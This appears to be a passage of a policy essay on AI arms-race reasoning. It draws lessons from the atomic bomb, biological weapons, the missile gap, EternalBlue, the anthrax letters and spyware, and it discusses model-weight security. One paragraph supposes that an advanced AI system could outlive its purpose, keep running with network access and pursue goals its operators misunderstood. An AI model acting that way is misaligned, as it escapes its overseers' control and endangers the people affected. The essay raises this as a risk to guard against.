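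Governments also influence companies. Anthropic said it couldn't rely on governments to require safeguards from everyone, partly because politicians favored competitiveness. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told *TIME* it made no sense for the company to bind itself alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no single company can slow down without help from regulators. Companies therefore cite a lack of regulation as the reason they can't slow down, even though they also warn governments that regulation would mean losing the race.

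The two arguments may come from different companies. Anthropic says it wants effective government action on safety, though Williams and Freund think it should push harder for regulation if it believes its own reasoning. A government could also break this circle more easily than a company, because it can require every developer in its territory to adopt the same safeguards.

Experts regard competition itself as a serious danger. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 specialists in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk. On average, the specialists gave a 16.6% chance that competition between developers or states would lead to catastrophic harm within five years if current practices continued. Catastrophic harm included more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. These estimates are personal judgements in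 a field with little data, and the researchers warn against reading the average as a measured frequency.

### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Rogoff writes that the United States and China are in an arms race that neither is willing to slow. He notes that American companies have repeatedly pulled ahead and China has quickly closed the gap. Rendall and colleagues judge that China isn't yet racing to superintelligence. Both views could be right, because a country can compete hard to sell and use AI without trying to build superintelligence.

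Official Chinese plans leave unclear whether the government gives priority to leading the world in AI or to spreading its use. A 2017 national plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, while the government's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 concentrates on spreading AI through industry, science and public services. In September 2025, the head of Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, said his company was working towards superintelligence. That is a company's goal rather than a state programme, although the government could adopt it as one.

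The short lag of Chinese open-weight models is ambiguous too. It shows that Chinese developers are capable and moving quickly, but not what their government wants to do with a lead. Publishing models is some evidence against a secret bid for dominance, since anyone can then use them, including Americans. But companies that are behind could equally be doing it to win customers and weaken their rivals' businesses.

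An American government that assumes the worst about China could start a race, but if it wrongly assumes that China is holding back, it may notice a secret programme too late. Better evidence would come from changes in Chinese behaviour, such as the state taking control of the largest computing centres or leading companies suddenly withholding their best models from publication.

### What a lead is worth

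Rogoff argues that staying ahead can't bring lasting safety if China can eventually copy or steal every major American breakthrough. Each lead would be temporary, so the United States would have to keep building more powerful systems, each possibly more dangerous than the last. He concludes that safety will eventually require international cooperation, as it did with nuclear weapons in the Cold War.

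By his argument, the question of whether a builder is replaceable also applies to countries. A country that advances mainly by copying can catch up but can't get ahead that way, so if China depends on American breakthroughs, an American slowdown would slow both countries. The companies' warning is strongest if China can make the same discoveries on its own, because American restraint might then let China take the lead.

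The best argument for staying ahead is that even a brief lead might be decisive. AI systems that can do AI research could build better systems, which could build better ones still. If this happened quickly, a country six months ahead might gain an overwhelming advantage before anyone copied its work. Rendall and colleagues describe fears that such a country could find and destroy an enemy's nuclear submarines or build a perfect missile defence, leaving the enemy unable to retaliate. For Americans who fear domination by an authoritarian state, coming second would then be a disaster even if every AI system worked as intended.

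Leopold Aschenbrenner made the more modest argument that a country can use part of its lead to make its systems safe. Anthropic's promise to delay when it leads rests on the same reasoning. This gives a government a reason to protect its lead against theft, but the lead makes the country safer only if the government uses it for testing.

James Fearon, a political scientist cited by Rendall and colleagues, expects that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence. If he is right, a short lead is less decisive and Rogoff's objection holds. Otherwise, a rival that sees itself falling behind has more reason to attack first. Taiwan, which China claims, makes much of the world's advanced chips, so Rendall and colleagues think a race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war.

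### Leaders who want the capability for themselves

Some political leaders want AI for reasons that have little to do with foreign rivals. They can use it for surveillance, propaganda and convincing fake recordings. Rogoff considers such political uses the most immediate danger from AI. He adds that rapid AI development could cause unrest, during which governments often expand their powers in the name of restoring order or protecting national security. Leaders can also justify expanding their powers by claiming that the country is in a race, because this lets them present a tool for domestic control as a defence against foreigners.

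Rendall and colleagues expect leaders to demand AI that serves their own interests rather than humanity's. Better control over AI systems doesn't solve this problem. A system that reliably obeys its operator is less likely to escape control, but it is also more useful to an operator who wants to stay in power illegally. Some police officers might refuse to spy on a journalist, for example, but an obedient AI system would do it.

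Even if an honest government starts an AI programme, a later one can misuse it. Philosophy Now's *No Consolation For Kalashnikov* considers a weapons designer whose country faces destruction by an aggressor. She has a good reason to design the weapon, but the design outlasts the emergency, and other people can later use it for purposes she would reject. An AI programme similarly leaves behind trained models, skilled staff, computing centres and perhaps secret legal powers. Because the government holds the model's parameters, a later leader could order the staff to remove safeguards. Rogoff thinks the United States under Trump can seem to be drifting towards authoritarianism, but he says a future Democratic administration might be just as willing to exploit AI politically.

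To prevent similar abuse inside companies, Anthropic recommends that developers of the most capable AI systems be able to stop even their own chief executive from getting around the rules on use. A government programme would need an equivalent restriction on presidents and ministers, and courts, legislators or independent inspectors would have to enforce it. These enforcers would need access to secret records and the power to stop the programme, and the leader they were meant to restrain might try to remove them.

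The specialists Saeri and colleagues surveyed also thought dangerous concentrations of power would be hard to prevent. They expected practical safety measures to bring the chance of catastrophic harm from competition below 10% over five years, but thought the chance of such harm from concentrated power would stay above 10% even with those measures.

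## What happened when governments built weapons because they feared an enemy had them?

The United States began building an atomic bomb because scientists feared that Germany would get one first, and it developed germ weapons partly for the same reason. After 1957 it built missiles to overcome a Soviet lead that didn't exist. American officials overestimated the enemy each time, and they continued each programme after learning of the mistake.

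### The atomic bomb

After German chemists split uranium in 1938, physicists who had fled Europe worried about what would follow. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt that he and the physicist Leo Szilard had prepared. Einstein wrote that powerful uranium bombs were "conceivable -- though much less certain" than other uses of the discovery, and that one such bomb, carried by boat, might destroy a whole port (reproduced in Carnegie Endowment, 2005).

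The evidence of a German project was slight. Einstein (1939) wrote to Roosevelt that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized, and that a senior official's son worked at a Berlin institute where scientists were repeating American experiments. The letter did not reach Roosevelt until October, according to the Library of Congress (2020). The Nuclear Museum reports that many scientists came to believe Germany was as much as two years ahead.

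American fear of a German atomic bomb peaked in mid-1942, as the historian Alex Wellerstein explains on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog. Arthur Compton, who ran the American bomb project's laboratory in Chicago, warned that the Germans could be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones would be ready. Compton had seen no intelligence about the German work. He assumed that the Germans knew whatever the Americans knew, which was cautious but also helped him argue for speeding up the American programme.

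The Germans knew much the same physics as the Americans. But in 1942, as the Americans moved from research to production, the German authorities decided that a bomb would take more effort than they could spare and that nobody else was likely to build one. They kept a small research programme on reactors. Their confidence that no one else would build a bomb lasted until the end of the war. Nuclear Secrecy Blog's *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project* (2013) quotes secret recordings of captured German physicists hearing the news of Hiroshima. Werner Heisenberg, the most famous of them, at first said that the bomb had nothing to do with atoms.

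The Manhattan Project spent about $2 billion and employed more than 100,000 people. It tested a bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, and American aircraft dropped two on Japan in August.

By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that Germany's atomic bomb work was making no real progress, because agents could easily follow Heisenberg's movements and saw no sign of the necessary factories. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, agreed in January 1944 that a German atomic weapon was unlikely, but he refused to treat this conclusion as final while there was any definite possibility that it was wrong.

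Such a standard is almost impossible to meet. Suppose officials think there is a 50% chance that an enemy has a large bomb project, and that a search would have an 80% chance of finding the project if it exists. A search that finds nothing lowers the chance that the project exists from 50% to about 17%. A second, independent search that also finds nothing lowers it to about 4%, but no number of searches can lower it to zero.

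The final evidence came from the Alsos mission, a team of scientists and intelligence officers who followed the Allied armies into Europe. They read captured documents, inspected laboratories, questioned scientists and tested river water for radioactivity. In November 1944 their scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and wasn't likely to have one in a reasonable time. Groves apparently wasn't fully convinced until the spring, when the Allies had seized the German materials and scientists.

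The project had started as a way to deter Germany, but by then it had become a way to attack Japan, which had no atomic weapons. In June 1943 Vannevar Bush, Roosevelt's chief scientific adviser on the war, had told the president that the emphasis of the work would change if they had Japan in mind. Wellerstein describes the shift as gradual. In February 1944 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told congressmen that the United States was probably in a race with the enemy, but in June he spoke of that race in the past tense.

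Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, was the only scientist who left Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, because Germany had abandoned its own project, which became clear in late 1944. *Leaving Manhatten Project* (Miller, 2005) quotes his original reasoning. He had persuaded himself that the Allies needed a bomb only to deter Germany by threatening retaliation, and he never imagined that they would use it, even against Germany. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls hearing General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, remark over dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies.

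Rotblat later said that the most common reason others stayed was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared that leaving would hurt their careers. He thought most were content to let someone else decide how to use their work.

Defenders of the project can fairly reply that the decision to build was reasonable given what people knew in 1941 and 1942, even though the fear proved mistaken. Wellerstein accepts that the fear was arguably justified until 1942, because the two countries were then in similar positions. A German bomb could have decided the war, so even a one-in-ten chance of one might have justified a very expensive precaution. Rotblat himself, who was not an absolute pacifist, said he couldn't guarantee that he would act differently in a similar situation.

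This reply justifies starting the project better than it justifies continuing it unchanged through 1944. It also doesn't explain why Groves waited until late 1943 to set up a dedicated intelligence group, more than a year after the move to production. A few dozen investigators would have cost very little compared with a uranium factory, and the government could have learned sooner from them whether Germany was likely to have a bomb.

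The American bomb also gave the Soviet Union a reason to build one. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, told Rotblat at Los Alamos that he feared a nuclear arms race between East and West. Soviet spies were already sending home details of the American work, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

### Biological weapons

Germany used disease for sabotage in the First World War (Geissler and Moon, 1999), and British and American planners feared it would do worse in the Second. But Hitler decided against an official biological warfare programme. Scientific American's *The Nazis' Biowarfare Program at Dachau* says his reasons remain unclear, though some people point to his experience of gas in the trenches or a fear of microbes.

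Japan was the country with a large programme. Its scientists had experimented on people in Manchuria since 1937, and its forces attacked Chinese cities with plague and cholera. Franz, Parrott and Takafuji, in *The U.S. Biological Warfare and Biological Defense Programs*, call it ironic that much of the American effort was a response to Germany. American experts had also earlier underestimated the danger. After the First World War, an army doctor, Leon Fox, concluded in a long report that modern sanitation had removed the threat of biological warfare, although Japan was already developing its weapons.

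Britain tested anthrax bombs on a Scottish island and made five million cattle cakes containing anthrax, intended for German livestock. Roosevelt approved an American programme in 1942, and by 1943 about 3,900 people worked at its main centre, Camp Detrick in Maryland. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* describes how Winston Churchill asked the United States in 1944 for 500,000 anthrax bombs, to retaliate if Hitler used germs first. The Americans built a huge plant in Indiana to fill the order, but it was still preparing for production when the war ended. Both leaders had promised to use biological weapons only in retaliation, but this did little to limit what they built, because retaliating takes the same bombs as attacking first.

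At the end of the war, the army wound down construction and testing, and the government sold the Indiana plant to a drug company. But research continued, and the government soon had new enemies to fear. A government committee warned in 1948 that the United States was especially vulnerable to secret biological attack, and two years later the Korean War raised fears of Soviet, Chinese and North Korean germ weapons. In 1951 the United States began its first peacetime production of biological weapons, starting with a bomb to destroy crops. By 1955 it was stockpiling the bacteria that cause brucellosis and tularemia, two diseases that people usually catch from animals. Franz and colleagues put the annual budget at $38 million by fiscal year 1966. Issues in Science and Technology attributes this growth to "bureaucratic momentum" as well as to fear of covert attack.

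President Richard Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme in November 1969 and extended the ban to toxins three months later. His advisers doubted that the weapons would be much use in battle. The United States could already deter a biological attack with nuclear weapons, and it had little interest in showing poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. It destroyed its stocks but kept a defensive programme, whose laboratories came under suspicion over the anthrax letters of 2001. In 1972 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned the development and possession of these weapons but did not provide for inspections.

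The Soviet Union then expanded its own programme. From 1973 it built up Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes and factories that employed more than 30,000 people at its height, according to its former deputy head, Ken Alibek. In his memoir *Biohazard* (1999), Alibek recalled that he and his colleagues thought Nixon's announcement was a trick and assumed the Americans had just hidden their work better. He changed his mind in late 1991, when he visited the American sites and found the weapons programme was gone. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the Soviet programme in 1992 and ordered an end to it.

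The Americans may have encouraged this mistake. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, wrote in 2000 that the FBI had used a double agent to pass Moscow false hints of a secret biological programme. If so, American intelligence officers were giving Moscow reason to doubt their own government's restraint.

This belief was only part of the reason for the Soviet expansion. Leading Soviet biologists wanted money for genetic engineering, and military research was a good way to get it. Believing that the Americans were cheating also made it easier for people to justify work that broke a treaty. The American renunciation didn't persuade the Soviet Union to stop, but it didn't lead to a biological attack on the United States either. The United States could no longer retaliate with biological weapons but still had more than 20,000 nuclear weapons, which suggests that a country can give up matching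 a particular weapon if it has another way to deter its use.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which can carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another. Two months later it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Many Americans concluded that the Soviet Union would soon have enough missiles to destroy American bombers on the ground. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories turned out rockets like sausages.

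American intelligence agencies set out their joint views in secret National Intelligence Estimates, which the government has since declassified. The table gives their figures for Soviet ICBMs.

| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBM force |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 10 prototypes between mid-1958 and mid-1959 |
| August 1958 | 100 about a year after the first 10, and 500 within another year or two |
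| February 1960 | 140 to 200 on launchers by mid-1961 |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 launchers |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers |

Historians usually estimate that the Soviet Union actually had about four ICBMs in the summer of 1961. The first Soviet ICBM was huge, expensive and slow to fuel, so Khrushchev built only a few and waited for a better design.

The early estimates were so high largely because analysts had little evidence of how many missiles Soviet industry was building, so they worked out how many it could build. In June 1961 the air force, which wanted more missiles of its own, thought the Soviet Union had at least 120 launchers, while the army and navy thought it had only a few.

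Photographs from spy satellites settled the dispute. American U-2 spy planes had found no large missile deployment, but they had covered only part of the country, and their flights ended when the Soviet Union shot one down in May 1960. In August 1960 the United States recovered its first film from a Corona spy satellite, which covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined. More missions over the next year let analysts check the places where they had expected to find missiles, which led to the September 1961 estimate.

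By that time the United States already had dozens of ICBMs, as well as missiles on submarines. John F. Kennedy had made the gap an issue in his 1960 election campaign. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in February 1961 that there was no gap, but the next month Kennedy asked Congress to pay for ten more missile submarines and for the capacity to build Minuteman ICBMs twice as fast. The build-up continued after the September estimate. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minutemen, 54 larger Titan missiles and 656 missiles on 41 submarines.

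McNamara explained the decision in a speech that year. He said he had seen no evidence in 1961 that the Soviet Union planned a large force, but it had the means to build one, and he had felt obliged to insure against that. With better information about Soviet plans, he said, the United States wouldn't have needed so many weapons. Soviet planners faced the same uncertainty about the Americans. Many historians think Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly to make up for the American lead, and by the end of the decade the Soviet Union had built more than 1,000 ICBMs.

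### Why officials got it wrong and carried on

In all these cases, officials couldn't see what a rival was doing, so they judged it by what they thought it could do. Compton assumed German physicists were as far along as he was, American analysts counted the missiles Soviet factories could make, and Soviet biologists assumed the Americans were continuing in secret. Some of the people who supplied these judgements also stood to gain from a bigger programme.

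But these cases are a biased sample, because they are famous for being false alarms. Governments have also underestimated rivals. On September 20, 1949, American intelligence analysts gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet atomic bomb. The Soviet Union had tested one three weeks earlier. Western governments were slow to grasp the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme too. An official in 1942 couldn't have known whether the German bomb would prove to be a false alarm, like the missile gap, or real, like the Soviet bomb. The cases are therefore a poor guide to how often such fears are false, but better evidence of how little governments spent on checking them before building weapons.

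A programme can outlive its original reason even if officials behave sensibly at every step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weapon will cost 10 in total and that protection against an enemy is worth 12, so the government starts work. By the time it learns that the enemy has no such weapon, it has spent 9, and finishing will cost only 1 more. Any other use worth more than 1 now justifies finishing, even if it is worth too little to have justified starting. Japan provided the other reason to continue with the atomic bomb, and the Soviet Union did for the biological weapons. A government that wants to be able to stop therefore has to decide beforehand what evidence would end the programme, and give the decision to stop to someone who doesn't run it.

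Each country found it hard to believe the other was holding back because it couldn't inspect the other's weapons sites. If Soviet experts had been able to visit the American sites in 1970, they could have learned then what Alibek learned in 1991, that the United States had given up its biological weapons program. Missiles were easier to check because each country could count the other's launchers with spy satellites, and in 1972 the two agreed to limit them. They also agreed to ban biological weapons that year, but they had no comparable way to check compliance.

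### How far AI resembles these weapons

The American government paid for the Manhattan Project and could have cancelled it. Most advanced AI is built by companies. If officials discovered that a rival's programme was imaginary, they could close their own laboratory, but the companies would carry on because customers would still pay for their AI. Commercial development also makes some capabilities easier to check. Companies sell or publish many of their models, so foreign governments can test them directly, as they could not with Soviet missiles, which were not for sale.

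This matters most for fears about criminals. A government that wants to know what a gang could do with an open-weight model can download the model and find out within days. The gang's skill and intentions remain uncertain, but unlike Groves, the government doesn't have to guess about the weapon itself. Its position is closer to his when it suspects a foreign state of hiding a more capable system. If a search would find a secret AI project only three times in ten, finding nothing lowers the estimated chance that one exists only from 50% to 41%.

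AI models are easy to copy, which further weakens the comparison with nuclear weapons. A bomb required uranium and enormous factories. Wellerstein, replying to a reader, points out that as the Manhattan Project grew, its size became evidence against a German bomb, since Germany could hardly have hidden or afforded anything similar. Training a leading AI model also takes large, visible computing centres, but a thief who copies the trained model doesn't need them. Biological weapons are a closer match. Germs multiply from a small sample, the same laboratories can make vaccines or weapons, and Biopreparat hid inside a civilian industry. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to verify an AI agreement, because one side's restraint on biological weapons failed to convince the other.

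The comparison is weakest where AI could act on its own. An unnecessary missile is expensive and may start a war by accident, but it sits in its silo until someone launches it. Biological agents can escape and spread, but they don't make plans. An advanced AI system that outlived its purpose might still be running every day, with access to networks and with goals that its operators had misunderstood. Keeping it would also cost very little after training, so officials would face less budget pressure to shut it down than they do to retire submarines.

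Some scholars reject the arms-race comparison. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, disputes that China is racing the United States to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", many of them in the technology industry. Rendall and colleagues add that neither country has yet imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. The United States has even loosened its restrictions on selling advanced chips to China.

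Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, objects to the term "arms race" in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). He argues that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, and that military spending on it hasn't grown in the way that defines an arms race. He still worries that competing armed forces will skimp on testing. The AI researcher Katja Grace made a different objection in *Time* in 2023. She argued that one side can at least hope to win an ordinary arms race, but if advanced AI may escape everyone's control, rushing to build it could harm even the country that builds it first.

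Grace's objection is the most damaging to the case for matching, because a government's own haste adds to the danger it fears. Rivals also have a reason to help each other, since neither wants the other to lose control. Rendall and colleagues note some precedent for this. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

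Ó hÉigeartaigh's objection is a reason to take the missile gap more seriously as a warning. The Soviet Union wasn't racing to build ICBMs in 1960, but the United States built hundreds because so many influential people believed the Soviets were.

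## What happened when governments' own dangerous tools or expertise got loose?

In 2017, North Korean and Russian hackers crippled hospitals, ports and factories with the help of a tool that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had apparently built for spying. In 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores that killed five Americans, and the FBI concluded that the sender worked at a US Army defence laboratory. Advocates of matching often leave out the risk that a lawful programme can become the source of the harm it was meant to prevent.

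### EternalBlue

EternalBlue was a program that used a flaw in Microsoft Windows to break into computers. The NSA has never publicly acknowledged making it, but former employees described its history to the *Washington Post*, in an article the Daily Herald reprinted as *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*. They said the agency's staff marvelled at the tool's power and worried about the havoc it could cause if it got out. Some officials discussed telling Microsoft about the flaw, but the agency kept using the tool for more than five years.

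In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing stolen NSA tools. The agency learned that EternalBlue might be among them and warned Microsoft, which released a patch on March 14, 2017. IBTimes UK's *Did the NSA know it was hacked?* reports that the agency didn't warn the public. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue and other tools on April 14. According to Check Point Research's *Brokers in the Shadows* (2017), one of the leaked tools had infected more than 400,000 computers in about 150 countries before the first famous attack using the leak began.

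That attack was WannaCry, which started on May 12, 59 days after the patch. It locked the files on hundreds of thousands of computers, demanded a ransom and disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea. NotPetya followed on June 27. It was designed to destroy data, though it looked like ransomware. The attack was aimed at Ukraine but spread to large companies elsewhere. Western governments blamed the Russian military.

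| Attack | Estimated damage | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| WannaCry, English health service | £92 million | The health department's calculation of lost care and computer repairs |
| WannaCry, worldwide | $4 billion | A model by Cyence, a firm that assesses risks for insurers |
| NotPetya, worldwide | More than $10 billion | A White House assessment that a former official confirmed to *Wired* magazine |

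The worldwide figures are rough. Merck, FedEx and Maersk, three of NotPetya's biggest victims, together reported losses of about $1.6 billion, so most of the $10 billion comes from estimates of what other victims lost. NotPetya also spread using stolen passwords, so it could reach patched computers and would have done some damage without EternalBlue, though nobody knows how much.

The NSA had a serious case for keeping the tool. A former official cited by IBTimes UK called the intelligence gathered with it "unreal". The agency has also said it discloses more than 90% of the flaws it reviews. If it disclosed all of them, it would lose a way to spy on hostile governments and terrorists, while rival agencies would keep theirs.

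Also, disclosing a flaw protects people only if someone else would otherwise have exploited it. In 2017 the RAND researchers Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart studied about 200 secret flaws and estimated that outsiders find and publish 5.7% of such a collection each year. At that rate, a flaw has only a 25% chance of being found and published within five years, so an official might reasonably expect that keeping it secret will do no harm.

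But this calculation leaves out theft. If thieves also have a 5% chance (an invented figure) of stealing the collection each year, the chance that the flaw gets out within five years rises to 42%. A theft is also worse than a rediscovery because the thieves get the whole collection at once, with finished tools for using it. AI weakens the case for secrecy further. If criminals search with similar AI models and the yearly rate of rediscovery rises to 30%, the five-year chance is 83% even without a theft.

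Techdirt's *NSA Was Concerned About Power Of Windows Exploit* (2017) criticizes the agency for seriously considering disclosure only when it could no longer prevent a leak. It is partly fair to answer, in the agency's defense, that the patch came out before the attacks and the victims should have installed it, but hospitals had two months to do so when they could have had five years. Over those five years, they would have replaced many of their old computers with new ones that already included the fix.

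Nobody has publicly established how the Shadow Brokers got the tools. A court sentenced one NSA contractor to nine years in prison for taking home a huge number of secret files over two decades, but prosecutors never showed that he was the source. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) lost its hacking tools to one of its own programmers, who copied them in 2016 and gave them to WikiLeaks, which began publishing them the next year. An internal review found that staff had shared administrator passwords and that the agency hadn't noticed the theft until WikiLeaks announced it. If the programmer had secretly sold the tools to a foreign government instead, the CIA might never have found out.

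A government can also lose control of a tool by using it. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that Chinese hackers had used versions of some NSA tools a year before the Shadow Brokers published them. Symantec thought the hackers might have reconstructed the tools from an NSA attack they had observed.

### Secret biodefence projects

After giving up biological weapons in 1969, the United States continued to research defences against them. The Biological Weapons Convention permits this research. It bans germs and toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful or protective justification, along with weapons designed to deliver them "for hostile purposes".

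Most defensive work, such as building detectors or training ambulance crews, plainly fits these rules. *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* describes a wide grey area around "threat assessment", in which scientists study what an enemy's weapon could do, sometimes by making part of it. Three secret American projects between 1997 and 2001 did this kind of work:

- In Clear Vision, the CIA built and tested copies of a Soviet bomblet to learn how well it would spread germs.
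- In Bacchus, a Pentagon agency tested whether a small group could build a germ factory from ordinary commercial equipment without attracting attention. The team managed it, and produced only harmless bacteria.
- In Jefferson, the Defense Intelligence Agency planned to recreate a modified form of anthrax that Russian scientists had made, to find out whether the vaccine given to American soldiers would work against it.

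The *New York Times* revealed the projects in an article on September 4, 2001. According to *Project Clear Vision*, that article and a book by the same three reporters are the only public sources on the projects, so outsiders can check few of the details.

MDWiki's *Project Jefferson* says that Pentagon lawyers reviewed Jefferson and judged it lawful. Clear Vision was harder to defend. Its supporters argued that a bomblet built to study an enemy's weapon isn't designed for hostile purposes. Critics replied that the treaty's exception for protective work covers germs and toxins but not bombs. The treaty created no court or inspectorate to settle the question.

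The projects did have benefits. Bacchus gave the government direct evidence of what a terrorist group might be able to do, and it is better to learn in a laboratory than in a war that a vaccine fails against a known strain. But a foreign government that discovered a secret American bomblet could not know why it was built. Soviet scientists had already justified their own illegal programme with the belief that Americans were cheating. In July 2001, weeks before the *Times* article, the United States had rejected a draft agreement that would have added inspections to the treaty.

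### The anthrax letters

Two weeks after the article appeared, someone posted letters containing anthrax to American news organisations. Letters to two senators followed in October. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The spores belonged to the Ames strain, which scientists had isolated from a dead Texas cow in 1981 and shared among research laboratories.

The FBI spent years investigating the wrong man, the former army scientist Steven Hatfill, and in 2008 the government agreed to a settlement worth $5.8 million. By then investigators suspected Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at the army's laboratory at Fort Detrick, the former centre of the American biological weapons programme. Ivins killed himself that July as prosecutors prepared to charge him. The FBI closed the case in 2010, concluding that he had acted alone and suggesting that he had wanted to revive interest in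 his troubled vaccine work.

No jury ever tested the evidence. Part of it was genetic. The spores in the letters included several rare variants that investigators also found in a flask in Ivins's care. A National Research Council committee reviewed the science in 2011 and found the results consistent with the flask being the source, but said that science alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. More than 100 people had access to the flask, and some of its contents had gone to other laboratories.

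The committee did not judge whether Ivins was guilty, and the FBI also relied on other evidence, such as his unusual late hours in the laboratory before each mailing. Even if the FBI was wrong about him, the strain makes it likely that the anthrax originally came from a research laboratory. Defensive research had required live anthrax and people who knew how to grow it, and a sender needed the same material and skill.

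The government responded to the letters by paying for much more such research. The number of laboratories registered to handle dangerous germs at the second-highest level of containment rose from 415 in 2004 to 1,362 in 2008, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. The office warned that no agency was responsible for judging the combined risk. In 2015 the army admitted that one of its sites in Utah had mistakenly been sending live anthrax to other laboratories because it had failed to kill the spores properly. The new laboratories also worked on vaccines and treatments, and the government tightened its checks on staff. But the attack had probably come from inside the research system, and the response gave many more people access to the same materials.

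### Police hacking and the spyware market

Police forces also acquired tools that criminals use. For decades, an officer with a court order could have a telephone company tap a suspect's line. In the 2010s, popular messaging services began to encrypt messages so that only the sender and receiver could read them, which made tapping the line much less useful. Police turned to breaking into the phone itself, often with tools from private companies. In 2016 the FBI paid outsiders about $900,000 to unlock a gunman's iPhone.

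Private companies sold similar tools to anyone who could afford them, often asking few questions. British intelligence believes that about 100 countries have bought commercial hacking tools or services, according to *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026). Some buyers were governments that spied on opposition politicians, journalists and dissidents. *Tackling the Proliferation of Cyber Intrusion Capabilities* (Paulus, 2025) gives the example of Jamal Khashoggi, a Saudi journalist whom his government spied on and then murdered in 2018.

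A democratic police force that buys spyware helps fund research that the seller can use in products for its other customers. It's hard to know how much this contributed to the market's growth, since repressive governments would probably have paid for such tools anyway. But democratic customers also make the business respectable, and they have a reason to oppose strict limits on it.

Export controls have not contained the spyware trade. *Policymakers Ignore Spyware Middlemen Driving Global Proliferation* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026), which covers an Atlantic Council report on brokers and resellers, describes one spyware maker that set up a reseller purely to promote its product outside Israel and get around European export rules. The tools also reach criminals. In 2015, hackers broke into the Italian company Hacking Team and published its files, and criminals were using some of its methods within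 days. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Indo-Pacific Could Shape Control of the Growing Spyware Market* reports that Mexican cartels and groups linked to Islamic State have used commercial tools for surveillance.

Britain and France began the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to set rules for this market. It produced a voluntary code for governments in April 2025, which 27 countries have signed, and guidelines for companies on November 11, 2026. Under the guidelines, sellers should vet customers, build in safeguards against misuse, and stop sales and support when serious misuse is a credible risk (Martin, 2026, *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms*). Companies that ignore the guidelines face no penalties. Governments are supposed to press them to comply, as buyers and as the authorities that license exports.

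Representatives of 43 countries attended the conference, but only 14 governments endorsed the guidelines. One was the United States, whose market gives it considerable influence over sellers. Israel, home to the maker of Pegasus spyware, did not endorse them. Greece and Hungary, whose governments have faced spyware scandals, are also missing from the list of endorsers in Dnews' *Η Ελλάδα δεν συνυπέγραψε τους διεθνείς κανόνες για το spyware*.

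The process has so far prompted more debate than change. A 2026 study described in the Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *International Cybersecurity Thermometer inches higher in 2026* (2026) found little evidence that the countries that signed the 2025 code had changed how they handle hacking tools. The Accord has a stake in the issue because it represents technology companies, whose products spyware makers attack, but independent observers have similar doubts. Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, a research institute, said in *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process* (Starks, 2026) that nobody has a clear way to track what governments are doing. Human rights groups wanted stricter measures, such as mandatory switches that would let a seller disable a misused tool.

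Panagiotopoulos adds that the process doesn't cover tools that governments develop themselves. EternalBlue would therefore have been outside its rules.

### Could a government's AI model leak in the same way?

A government programme is more likely to leak a dangerous tool when many people have access to it. As an invented example, suppose each person with access has a 1 in 10,000 chance of stealing the tool in a given year. With 50 people, the chance of at least one theft in five years is about 2.5%. With 1,000 people, it is about 39%. Background checks can lower each person's chance, but a government that wants to catch up with a rival quickly will also need to hire quickly.

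RAND (2024) advised AI developers to keep fewer copies of a model's parameters, give fewer people access to them and watch for disloyal staff. None of these measures was widely used at the time. By mid-2025, OpenAI was restricting employees to projects they had clearance for and keeping its internal systems offline by default, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*.

Parameters are also easy to copy, though less so than a hacking tool like EternalBlue, which fits on any memory stick. A leading model's parameters can fill a large disk, so a company can slow a theft by limiting how much data leaves its computers. If a model takes up a terabyte and only a gigabyte a day can leave unnoticed, a thief needs almost three years to get it out. Anthropic uses such a limit and also requires two people to approve access to parameters, according to a security researcher's account,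 *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). But once a complete copy is out, it can be duplicated as easily as any other file.

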